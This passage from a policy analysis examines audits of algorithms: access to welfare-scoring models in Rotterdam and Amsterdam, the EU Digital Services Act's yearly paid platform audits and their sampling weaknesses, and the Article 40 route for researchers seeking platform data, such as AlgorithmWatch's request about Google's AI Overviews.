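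The evidence from both cities therefore supports Casper and colleagues' case for "outside-the-box" access, which includes data and documentation, more than their case for white-box access. Searches that follow a model's gradients would not have worked on Rotterdam's decision trees, whose scores change in steps. The case for examining a model's internals is stronger for language models, which accept almost any text, and neither city tested one.

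Rotterdam also shows a limit of black-box testing, because even black-box access requires a legal right or the owner's consent when the public can't use the system. Although anyone can buy a Facebook ad, nobody outside the city could submit thousands of invented welfare recipients to Rotterdam's system and read their scores.

### Privacy, gaming and trade secrets

Privacy is the most serious objection to deep access in welfare, where records can cover mental health, debts and relationships. Such records can easily leak, as happened in Rotterdam. Amsterdam reduced this risk by running the reporters' tests on its own computers and returning only totals for eight groups. The reporters had to trust the totals. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some differences were too large to be rounding errors. An audit office with a right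 to the records could run such tests itself, which would remove much of the need for trust.

The objection that people would game a disclosed model is weaker. The reporters called it "completely baseless" for the systems they had investigated. That goes a little too far, because Rotterdam's variables included how often someone had emailed the city, which people can change. But they cannot change other variables, such as their age. Where gaming is a danger, an authority can show the model to auditors without publishing it. The reporters put the Rotterdam model online only after the city had stopped using it.

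To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying the model. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock version and submit them to run on the real one, or, like nuclear inspectors, work on site, in a secure room. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both familiar from financial auditing, would protect information that auditors remember. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly recruit them.

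An audit of a highly capable model might also uncover ways to misuse it. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) therefore proposes security clearances for auditors who examine the internals of such models. Clearances would make sense for audits of dangerous capabilities, but they would be excessive for a welfare model and would exclude most of the journalists and campaigners who have found harms so far.

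## The yearly paid audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year, so these are second-party audits. The auditors have a legal right to a platform's data, staff and test systems, whereas reporters negotiated with Rotterdam for a year to get one model file. The first reports came out at the end of 2024, and the third round was still incomplete at the start of December 2026.

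### How the audit works

The platform chooses the audit firm, but must first check that the firm is independent and competent. Article 37 sets the conditions, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, a limit that no firm will reach before the 2030s.

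The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), allow the firm that audits a company's accounts to audit its DSA compliance too. Legal scholars had warned about this double role.

Before testing starts, the platform must describe its internal controls (the checks it runs on its own compliance) and the benchmarks it uses to judge the results. The auditor can then ask for any data it needs, including personal data, question staff, visit offices and use the platform's test systems. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods or choice of samples. Auditors of hiring software have no comparable rights under New York's law.

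For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply. Each conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. An auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why and leave the obligation unjudged.

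One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers learn little from the overall opinion. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have a 95% chance of a negative overall opinion.

The auditor recommends a remedy and a deadline for each problem. Within a month, the platform must adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full text.

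The European Commission expected publication to bring a "step-change" in transparency and to let the public compare platforms. But when someone asked for a platform's risk assessment, the Commission refused, citing a general presumption against disclosure. It argued that this helped protect the purpose of the independent audit. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took the preliminary view that relying on this presumption was maladministration.

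### The audit risk model

An auditor cannot check everything, so it has to decide how much testing is enough. The Commission's rules borrow a method from financial auditing that divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts. Inherent risk is the risk that the service breaks the rules because of its nature and use. Control risk is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to catch and correct an error in what it reports. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses the error too. The regulation does not prescribe a formula, but financial auditors traditionally multiply the three:

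audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor is examining whether a platform tells people what it decided about the posts they reported. The auditor will accept a 5% risk of wrongly approving the platform. It puts inherent risk at 0.8, because the platform handles millions of reports in many languages, and control risk at 0.5, because the platform's own checks would miss about half of the serious failures. Detection risk may be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the auditor's tests may miss no more than one in eight of the failures that got past the platform's checks.

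If better controls lowered the control risk to 0.1, the auditor could accept a detection risk of 0.625 and do far less testing. But much of the information about controls comes from the platform. If the auditor assumes a control risk of 0.1 when it is actually 0.5, and tests accordingly, the risk of a wrong approval is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 25%, five times what the auditor intended.

Auditors have not always relied on the platforms' controls. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that Zalando's auditors never considered the company's controls sufficient on their own. It also found that no platform's controls over its recommender system (the software that picks what users see) were good enough to replace direct tests. KPMG audits several platforms, so it has an interest in how people see these audits.

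### How many cases an auditor has to check

If a share *p* of all cases is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases all turn out to be sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 5%, the chance that 59 cases are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who checks 59 cases and finds no fault can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

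| Cases checked, with no fault found | Fault rate the auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 16 | Above 17% |
| 25 | Above 11% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) compared how the auditors chose their samples in the first round of audits. EY typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found a fault. In its report on Snapchat, EY also set a limit of 5% for actual or projected errors. A faultless sample of 25 cannot by itself show that a platform is within that limit, because if 5% of cases were faulty, a sample that size would still contain no faults more than a quarter of the time. Deloitte's report on the online shop Zalando describes a test of 16 notices, which would be even weaker evidence unless Zalando had received very few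 notices.

Small samples are easier to defend when they are only part of the evidence. If software sends every receipt the same way, an auditor who has read the code may need to see only a few receipts. This reasoning doesn't work for decisions that thousands of moderators make in different languages, or for recommendations that change with each user.

An overall sample can also miss a problem that affects one group. The regulation requires auditors to consider minors, minorities and personalised content when they choose samples. To rule out a 5% fault rate separately in each of the EU's 24 official languages, an auditor would need 24 × 59 = 1,416 faultless cases.

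Sekwenz and colleagues propose a separate sample for each risk, such as posts from the weeks before an election in the country concerned. At least two people would judge every post against written legal criteria, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. The timing of the sample also matters, because an auditor can find what the platform failed to remove among posts that are still online, but needs deleted posts to find what it removed wrongly. Outside researchers usually cannot see deleted posts, so seeing them is one of the clearest advantages of an auditor's legal access.

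### Who audited whom in 2024

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round. The descriptions of sampling are from Sekwenz and colleagues.

| Auditor | Services | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, five Google services including YouTube, Apple's App Store, Pinterest, Snapchat | Usually 25 items, checked for a yes-or-no property |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Bing, Booking.com, Zalando | Partly statistical, partly the auditor's judgement |
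| KPMG | TikTok, Amazon, AliExpress | Random, with larger samples where controls were riskier |
| FTI Consulting | X | Random |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | Not statistical |

The reports run to hundreds of pages but often leave out the details needed to repeat a test. Deloitte, for example, mentioned mathematical models for choosing the sample size without naming them. The regulation requires auditors to justify both the sample size and the sampling method.

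### Obligations the auditors left unjudged

In its first report on Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on risk assessment, manipulative design and the protection of minors. KPMG reached no conclusion on six provisions in its TikTok audit. The Commission was investigating both platforms, and EY argued that the investigations might produce significant evidence that contradicted its own.

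Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calls these gaps illegitimate. He points out that Article 37 does not exempt obligations under investigation from audits, and that EY reported that Meta cooperated fully. A platform could also have removed sensitive findings from the public version of the audit report. By contrast, FTI Consulting assessed and criticised X's handling of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating X.

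Holznagel has the better argument. The regulation lets an auditor withhold a conclusion for lack of assurance, but a regulator might find more evidence after any audit. EY could have reported what it found and added that the investigation might lead to a different conclusion. Instead, readers got no conclusion on the obligations where the Commission suspected a breach.

The practice continued in 2025, when the auditor gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because of the number of investigations. Across all the services in that round, auditors reached no conclusion on the duty to assess systemic risks in 18% of cases, and on the duty to reduce them in 17%. The Commission has demanded information from platforms most often about these two duties.

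### Who defines compliance

Many DSA duties depend on vague words such as "timely" or "frequently". EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated in its report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Facebook counted handling certain complaints within 72 hours as timely. It considered a user to be "frequently" posting clearly illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and the penalty began with a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

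He argues that an auditor who accepts the platform's definitions ends up checking whether the platform meets its own standards. He describes the risk fairly, but the Commission's own rules encourage the practice by telling auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor has remarks about, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An audit firm that follows this guidance can hardly fail a platform for setting easy benchmarks. Publishing the definitions has at least allowed outsiders to criticise them.

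Some problems required little interpretation. Article 38 obliges the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling (predicting people's interests from their data). Campaign groups had complained that users of Facebook and Instagram could not make this choice permanent. EY's reports did not mention the problem, although an auditor could have checked for it with a phone and a test account.

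### How the auditors tested algorithms

EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. The regulation requires auditors to test algorithms only where they have "reasonable doubts" or consider tests necessary, though its preamble suggests running tests in simulated environments or on the live service. Holznagel thinks that years of research, journalism and leaks about recommender systems should have given any auditor reasonable doubts.

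Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined how four first-round reports handled the same three duties:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system during the period |
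| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the ages users stated; Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of the Commission's proceedings |
| Allow no ad targeting based on sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested whether software blocked forbidden keywords |

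EY's test of YouTube's settings came closest to checking what users experience. EY's test at Meta would have passed a setting that had no effect. None of the methods for checking the ban on using sensitive data to target ads would catch an advertiser who reached people with an illness through a permitted interest that many of them share. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services work differently.

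TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, acknowledged that it could not assess something fully, while YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions on evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider no stronger. Under the regulation, auditors who lack evidence should give no conclusion rather than a negative one. If platforms see that auditors who admit such limits give worse marks, they have a reason to hire less candid auditors.

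The study covers only the public versions of four reports, and the auditors may have done more than they described. But it identifies a weakness in relying on what a platform provides. Solarova and colleagues cite research on accounts that had never commented on a TikTok video. TikTok still explained 34% of the videos it recommended to them with the words "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that every video came with an explanation would have missed that these explanations were false.

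### A proposal to test with simulated users

Academics and journalists already test platforms with sock-puppet accounts, which are automated fake users. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add this method. To test the ban on profiling minors for ads, auditors would create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and others for users aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, sexes and countries in both groups. Each account would search for and watch videos about its interest, such as gaming or fitness, and then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditors would count how many ads matched each account's interest. If minors did not see significantly fewer matching ads than adults, the auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

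That last step is a mistake. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a platform could fail the test because the auditors used too few accounts. A platform could also pass while breaking the law if it showed known minors fewer such ads, because the law bans them altogether. A better test would give teenage accounts different viewing histories, have them all watch the same videos, and check whether their ads still differed according to their past interests.

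The broader proposal is sound because simulated users can reveal what a recommender system does over several weeks, whereas checking a setting once shows only that it worked that day. But auditors need a new program for each platform and question, the simulated users behave more simply than people do, and other teams have had trouble reproducing such studies' results. The method also cannot assess staffing, complaint handling or security, so Solarova and colleagues would use it alongside conventional audits. A paid auditor could combine the two by comparing what the simulated users saw with the platform's internal records.

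### Better marks in 2025

KPMG's comparison of the first two rounds shows fewer negative conclusions in the second:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025 the pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive overall opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their required reports by December.

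The improvement is hard to interpret. The percentages cover only the obligations that auditors judged, so they leave out many of the most disputed duties. The second round also included four new services. Platforms had a year to fix problems and document their procedures, which probably explains part of the change, but auditors may also have become more lenient or settled on easier tests. Nobody can separate these causes, because no two firms audited the same service in the same year.

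Audit conclusions can change sharply from one year to the next. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 and had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Its 2025 auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion for every obligation within the article, so a single failure could count several times. Not all auditors followed the rule for overall opinions either. X received a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations, although it had no negative conclusion on any obligation.

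Auditors gave negative conclusions most often on duties they could check from records. Negative conclusions rose from 15% of cases in 2024 to 43% for the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about their reports and how to appeal. For duties on recommender systems, they fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the duty, to zero. Yet recommender systems were the second most frequent subject of the Commission's demands for information.

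This pattern is consistent with audit capture, a concern Hartmann and colleagues share, because firms that depended on their clients might criticise late notifications but not the systems that bring in revenue. It is equally consistent with honest auditors who know how to check whether a notification was late but not how to assess a recommendation algorithm. The many negative conclusions do at least rule out the crudest form of capture, in which auditors always pass the clients who pay them.

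### The auditors' case

The auditors had to apply a new law with few precedents. For example, the DSA requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors, but the Commission published no guidelines on what that meant until July 2025, after two audit periods had begun. KPMG attributes the many comments on risk assessment to the law's broad and subjective wording, and wants more guidance. An accounting firm that invented its own legal standard would risk a dispute with its client and being contradicted by the Commission or a court.

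There is also a good argument against very detailed rules. Solarova and colleagues criticise the inconsistency between audits, but accept that rigid standards could suit some platforms badly and fail to keep up as algorithms change. Holznagel welcomes different interpretations because auditors, regulators and campaigners could then work towards a common standard through debate. This would only be possible if auditors stated their interpretations, which most did not do.

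Auditors can reasonably be cautious about what counts as a proportionate measure, because they lack guidance. But the lack of guidance does not explain why an auditor failed to check whether a privacy setting stays switched on, or chose a sample too small for its own error limit. The task's newness also becomes a weaker excuse with each yearly audit.

### The 2026 round and Pornhub

The third round of audits has a wider scope. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, by KPMG staff in Compact, lists the additions, which include a code of conduct on disinformation for the platforms that signed it and the new rules on data access for researchers. The guidelines on minors are not binding, but auditors can use them as a benchmark. The guidelines treat self-declared age as insufficient and recommend age verification for high-risk content. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services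 Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their own measures with these guidelines.

The clearest disagreement so far between a platform and its paid auditor is over age checks at Pornhub. The company again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

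Pornhub's argument is worth considering, since some users probably would move to sites with fewer safeguards. But it concerns whether age verification works, and the company used it to justify not introducing a measure that the guidelines recommend for this kind of content. FTI had to judge the claim on its merits, and critics had found that most first-round reports lacked this kind of judgment.

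Pornhub did not change its policy after FTI's first negative finding, and the second finding carries no penalty either. An auditor can only report and recommend, so only the Commission can issue an order or a fine.

Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT to its list in August 2026. A new service's first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor must finish within a year of the period's start, so the first reports on these three services are due around the end of 2027.

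## Researcher access to platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, including data on questions that the paid auditors did not judge. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, by the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes one of the first requests for a company's internal data under this article. In late October 2025 the group asked for Google's figures on whether AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, keep people from visiting news sites and other websites. More than a year later, nothing published suggests that the group has received them.

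### Two routes to data

Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as posts that anyone can read. Researchers apply directly to the platform, which may let them search a content library or use a programming interface. *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU and use it only for that purpose. Non-profit groups and independent researchers can apply without belonging to a university.

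Article 40(4) covers data that platforms don't publish, such as what individual users saw or the results of internal experiments. A national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator vets the researchers and requires the platform to provide the data. Researchers must meet conditions similar to those for public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to make their results publicly available free of charge.

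Under the Irish guide, campaign groups can qualify as research organisations if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, describes the route as open only to academic institutions, but the Irish guide is the better authority here.

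The Digital Services Act has no separate access category for journalists. A reporter can get non-public data only through a research organisation, for example by joining a university project. Even for public data, a reporter at a commercial newspaper may struggle to show independence from commercial interests. Non-profit newsrooms such as ProPublica and Lighthouse Reports are better placed to show this, but they would probably also need a research partner to get non-public data.

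The route for public data gives platforms a lot of discretion. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 27 respondents had applied to a platform's existing access programme. Two received everything they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing.

Researchers can take a platform to court. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reports that the campaign group Democracy Reporting International won such a case against X. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, the ruling confirmed that researchers have an enforceable right to public data and can sue in the country where they are based. The Commission can also fine platforms for denying access, and has already fined X.

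### What AlgorithmWatch wanted to know

AlgorithmWatch could test some of Google's claims without special access. Google had said it would not show AI Overviews for news or political topics. In September 2025 the group searched for information about the German government and got several Overviews that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. That month it joined media organisations in a complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator. Later tests produced fewer Overviews on politics, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether the complaint had caused the change.

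The effect on traffic is much harder to measure from outside. A newspaper can count the readers who arrive from Google, but not the people who read a summary without clicking. In its press release, AlgorithmWatch therefore asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the Overview.

Those counts would be useful but could mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that people click on a website after 60% of searches without an Overview and 35% of searches with one. The Overviews would not account for the whole 25-point difference if Google tends to show them for simple questions, such as the height of a mountain, which people often settle without clicking anyway. An experiment that showed Overviews only to randomly chosen users would avoid this problem. Researchers can request the results of such experiments, known as A/B tests, but AlgorithmWatch's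 public descriptions of its request do not mention them.

AlgorithmWatch also has to show that lost traffic is a systemic risk and not just a commercial dispute between Google and publishers. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* lists the meaning of "systemic risk" among the open questions about Article 40. AlgorithmWatch argues that reliable news will stop being a viable business if readers no longer reach the sites that produce it, which would harm media pluralism and freedom of information. This argument seems a good enough reason to investigate, since the research is meant to find out whether the risk is real.

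### From application to data

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal, separately for each service. They must describe the data, explain why and for how long the project needs it, and set out how they will protect it. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data not listed in them.

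Applicants in the EU can start with their own country's coordinator, which gives a first opinion, or go straight to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. In both cases, the coordinator in the platform's country decides. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur can assess AlgorithmWatch's application, but Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán decides on it because Google's EU base is in Ireland. When the Irish regulator published its survey, it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services subject to the strictest DSA rules.

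If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets out the data, the form of access, and the dates access begins and ends. The coordinator must publish an overview of the request on the portal, so outsiders should be able to see when it has approved a project.

The platform can then ask for an amendment, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to serve the purpose of the research. If the coordinator rejects the amendment, the platform can ask for mediation.

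| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator in the platform's country | 80 working days |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Platform and coordinator | 40 working days |

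The time limits add up to about eight months if the platform uses every step. Court cases could add to this. The coordinator can also extend the first step if it gives reasons and a new date, and the regulation sets no maximum for that extension.

The coordinator also decides how researchers will access the data. The platform might send them files or provide access through an interface. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that limits what researchers can copy or remove. Its operator must log their access and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform must supply the documentation needed to understand the data. It cannot add its own rules on deletion or ban standard analysis software unless the reasoned request allows this.

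Vetted researchers may not share the data with peer reviewers or use it for a second project. This makes the findings harder to check. Another team that wanted to repeat an analysis of Google's data would need its own application and approval.

### Twenty-seven requests before the rules were ready

AlgorithmWatch submitted its first request for internal data, about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, on 17 February 2024, the day the main DSA rules began to apply. The Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules, which took effect long after the elections.

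Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, tested the system more widely by sending requests to the coordinators of all 27 EU countries between March and June 2024. Six requests concerned large platforms with a base in the coordinator's country, including YouTube and Amazon, and the other 21 concerned Wikipedia. The researchers asked for statistics on illegal content, such as how much the platform removed and how quickly.

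Of the 27 authorities, 25 replied, but none of the requests produced data. Many authorities were waiting for the Commission's detailed rules or for national legislation. The authorities in Luxembourg, Sweden and Malta agreed to process the request but then changed their minds. Slovenia's authority said national law prevented it from processing an application in English.

These results are better evidence of how unprepared the authorities were than of whether they supported the research. They also depend partly on the choice of Wikipedia, because 12 coordinators pointed out that it had recently established itself in the Netherlands and was now the Dutch authority's responsibility. Still, Halil and colleagues had asked only for statistics, so the failure had little to do with user privacy.

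### A rejection in February 2026

The first researchers to apply under the finished rules also had difficulty. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their request for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates. They asked for public posts that TikTok's interface did not reliably provide, and for internal data such as reported content and moderation guidelines.

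They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, through the Dutch coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. According to the regulator, the researchers had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers
- written enough about their independence from commercial interests
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements
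- justified the data and the time period they asked for
- explained what they could publish without endangering personal data

The applicants worked full time at universities, but they failed to prove their status because their evidence was in a language that the Irish authority, Coimisiún na Meán, does not accept. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that it assesses documents only in English or Irish. The Dutch coordinator's opinion was not binding, and the whole decision fell under Irish law. A translation would have fixed the problem with the evidence of status, but not the other four problems.

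Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They prepared the application like a research grant proposal, but a coordinator needs a legal file that could survive a challenge in court. They now recommend involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also think they applied too early, before the coordinators had published much of their guidance.

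That last point counts against the authorities too. The Irish regulator published guidance for applicants in February 2026, the month of the rejection, so the first applicants had to meet standards they could not yet read in detail. Two members of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on Article 40. If they could not prepare an acceptable application, most other researchers probably could not have either.

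As Goanta and Iamnitchi acknowledge, strict vetting has a purpose, because data that reveals how someone manipulated an election can also reveal how to do it. But a missing translation is harmless, so a coordinator could request the right document within days and reserve close scrutiny for the security plan.

### 602 planned applications and 49 actual ones

Researchers had shown strong interest before the rules took effect. A survey by the Irish regulator from March to May 2025 received 116 responses, mostly from universities. Of these, 103 planned to apply within a year of the launch, submitting 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months. They were most interested in TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, and 42% named risks to public debate, elections and public security as their main subject.

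The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, more than six months after the launch. It mentions AI features among the main topics. The total was only about a ninth of what 103 survey respondents had planned for the first six months, though the survey was not a reliable forecast because it spread through researchers' own networks and asked about intentions.

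Lack of funding is one likely reason. In the survey, 58% of respondents expected funding to be a barrier, 47% were concerned about the application process and 45% about meeting the compliance requirements. Only 16% had full funding for their planned projects. A successful application does not come with funding, and some respondents' funding depended on getting the data.

Applicants also need equipment and legal help. Only 39% of respondents had access to a secure processing environment, and 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying a platform. The survey took place before anyone had gone through the process, and the rejection in February may have discouraged more people since. A university can spread the cost of lawyers and security staff over many projects more easily than a small campaign group can.

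### How far the AI Overviews request has got

Some accounts describe requests for data as if researchers already had access. The Commission announced 49 applications, which the coordinators were still assessing. MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026), which was based on that announcement, reported that 49 researchers "have used the mechanism". AlgorithmWatch had only submitted a request when its press release described the group as one of the first to use the new rules "to gain access" to internal data.

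AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the Bundesnetzagentur in the week the rules took effect, so the 80 working days would have run out in late February 2026. Neither the group nor the regulators seem to have announced a decision. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a 2026 article by the Irish law firm Matheson, reports that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet sent a reasoned request to any platform. On 16 September 2026, Bruns reported from Weller's talk that coordinators had still not approved any application under Article 40(4). He also wrote that a "few" researchers had succeeded under Article 40, but that count appears to include requests for public data.

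Google therefore did not have to give AlgorithmWatch any data under Article 40(4) before mid-September, and there is no sign that this has changed. The regulator may still be assessing the application or may have rejected it without either side saying so.

This delay has come from vetting, not from platforms' objections, because platforms can object only after a coordinator has approved a request. Even if Google had used every day allowed for amendments and mediation, a request from late October 2025 would have completed the process by about the start of July 2026. Weller described several rounds of questions between coordinators and applicants, so incomplete applications are probably one reason vetting is slow. The Irish regulator's workload may be another, since it decides on requests for data from most of the services that researchers want to study.

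Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) reports that Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40%. They found no measurable improvement in how users rated the search results or how easily they found information. Agarwal and Sen almost certainly did not use Article 40(4), since no application had succeeded by mid-September.

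Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and she wants regulators to act on the study. In September 2025 a US judge had declined to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI products because he had no evidence that those products caused harm. The study came too late for that case, but competition authorities in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India are still investigating.

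Google's records could still show whether the loss is similar in each EU country, whether small news sites lose more than large ones, and what Google knew when it assessed the risk. But the study weakens the case for waiting to act until a vetted researcher has the data.

### What counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the Commission's detailed rules define "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) examined how companies have tried to define the term in ten submissions to the Commission, which covered 15 of the 25 services. Booking.com and Amazon wanted it to mean only raw, quantitative datasets, whereas X objected to giving researchers raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for instance by building tools to record things they do not currently record.

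Limiting researchers to quantitative data is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rules, which give examples that are not purely quantitative, such as records of changes to moderation systems and archives of moderated posts. It would also shut out researchers who want to know why a company made a decision, since they are more likely to learn this from internal documents than from numbers.

Meta has a better point, because a right to existing records is different from a right to have a company's engineers carry out new measurements, and the rules allow a platform to object that the data does not exist. However, this objection should not protect a company that has the records and only needs to add them up. Google could hardly use it against AlgorithmWatch, since Google sells clicks to advertisers and seems very likely to record whether people click on its search results.

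The catalogues platforms have published since November 2025 also reflect these disagreements. Annabell writes that Google and Meta mostly link to existing datasets and interfaces, while the online shop Zalando lists the widest range, including A/B tests and moderation documents. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers can request data that the catalogues don't list, but they then have to guess what a company holds and describe it precisely enough to satisfy a coordinator.

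### Privacy

Platforms told the Commission that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it negligently. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. This shows that the platforms are inconsistent, but the danger remains, because a leak of people's private viewing histories would be just as harmful if a university caused it.

A platform cannot refuse a request simply because the dataset contains personal data. Article 40(4) legally obliges the platform to provide the data, and under the Commission's rules this obligation gives it a basis for sharing personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Researchers need their own legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, and must show that they have assessed the risks.

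Some uncertainty remains about how the GDPR applies to researcher access. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). They cover topics including advertising, recommender systems and the protection of minors, but have no section on researcher access. Coordinators can consult privacy authorities about individual applications, which may lead to good decisions but will take more time.

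The privacy risk depends on the data requested. In the Irish survey, 34% of respondents expected to ask for data that directly identified people, and 53% for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Pseudonymised data still counts as personal data under the GDPR, because someone may be able to work out who the people are. AlgorithmWatch's question needs only totals, so privacy would be a poor reason to refuse the request as long as Google left out very small groups.

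### Trade secrets and mediation

A company may also fear that researchers will reveal information useful to its competitors. Under the Commission's rules, commercial interests can justify changing how researchers get access, but they don't automatically justify refusing it. The coordinator must consider whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether security measures would prevent it.

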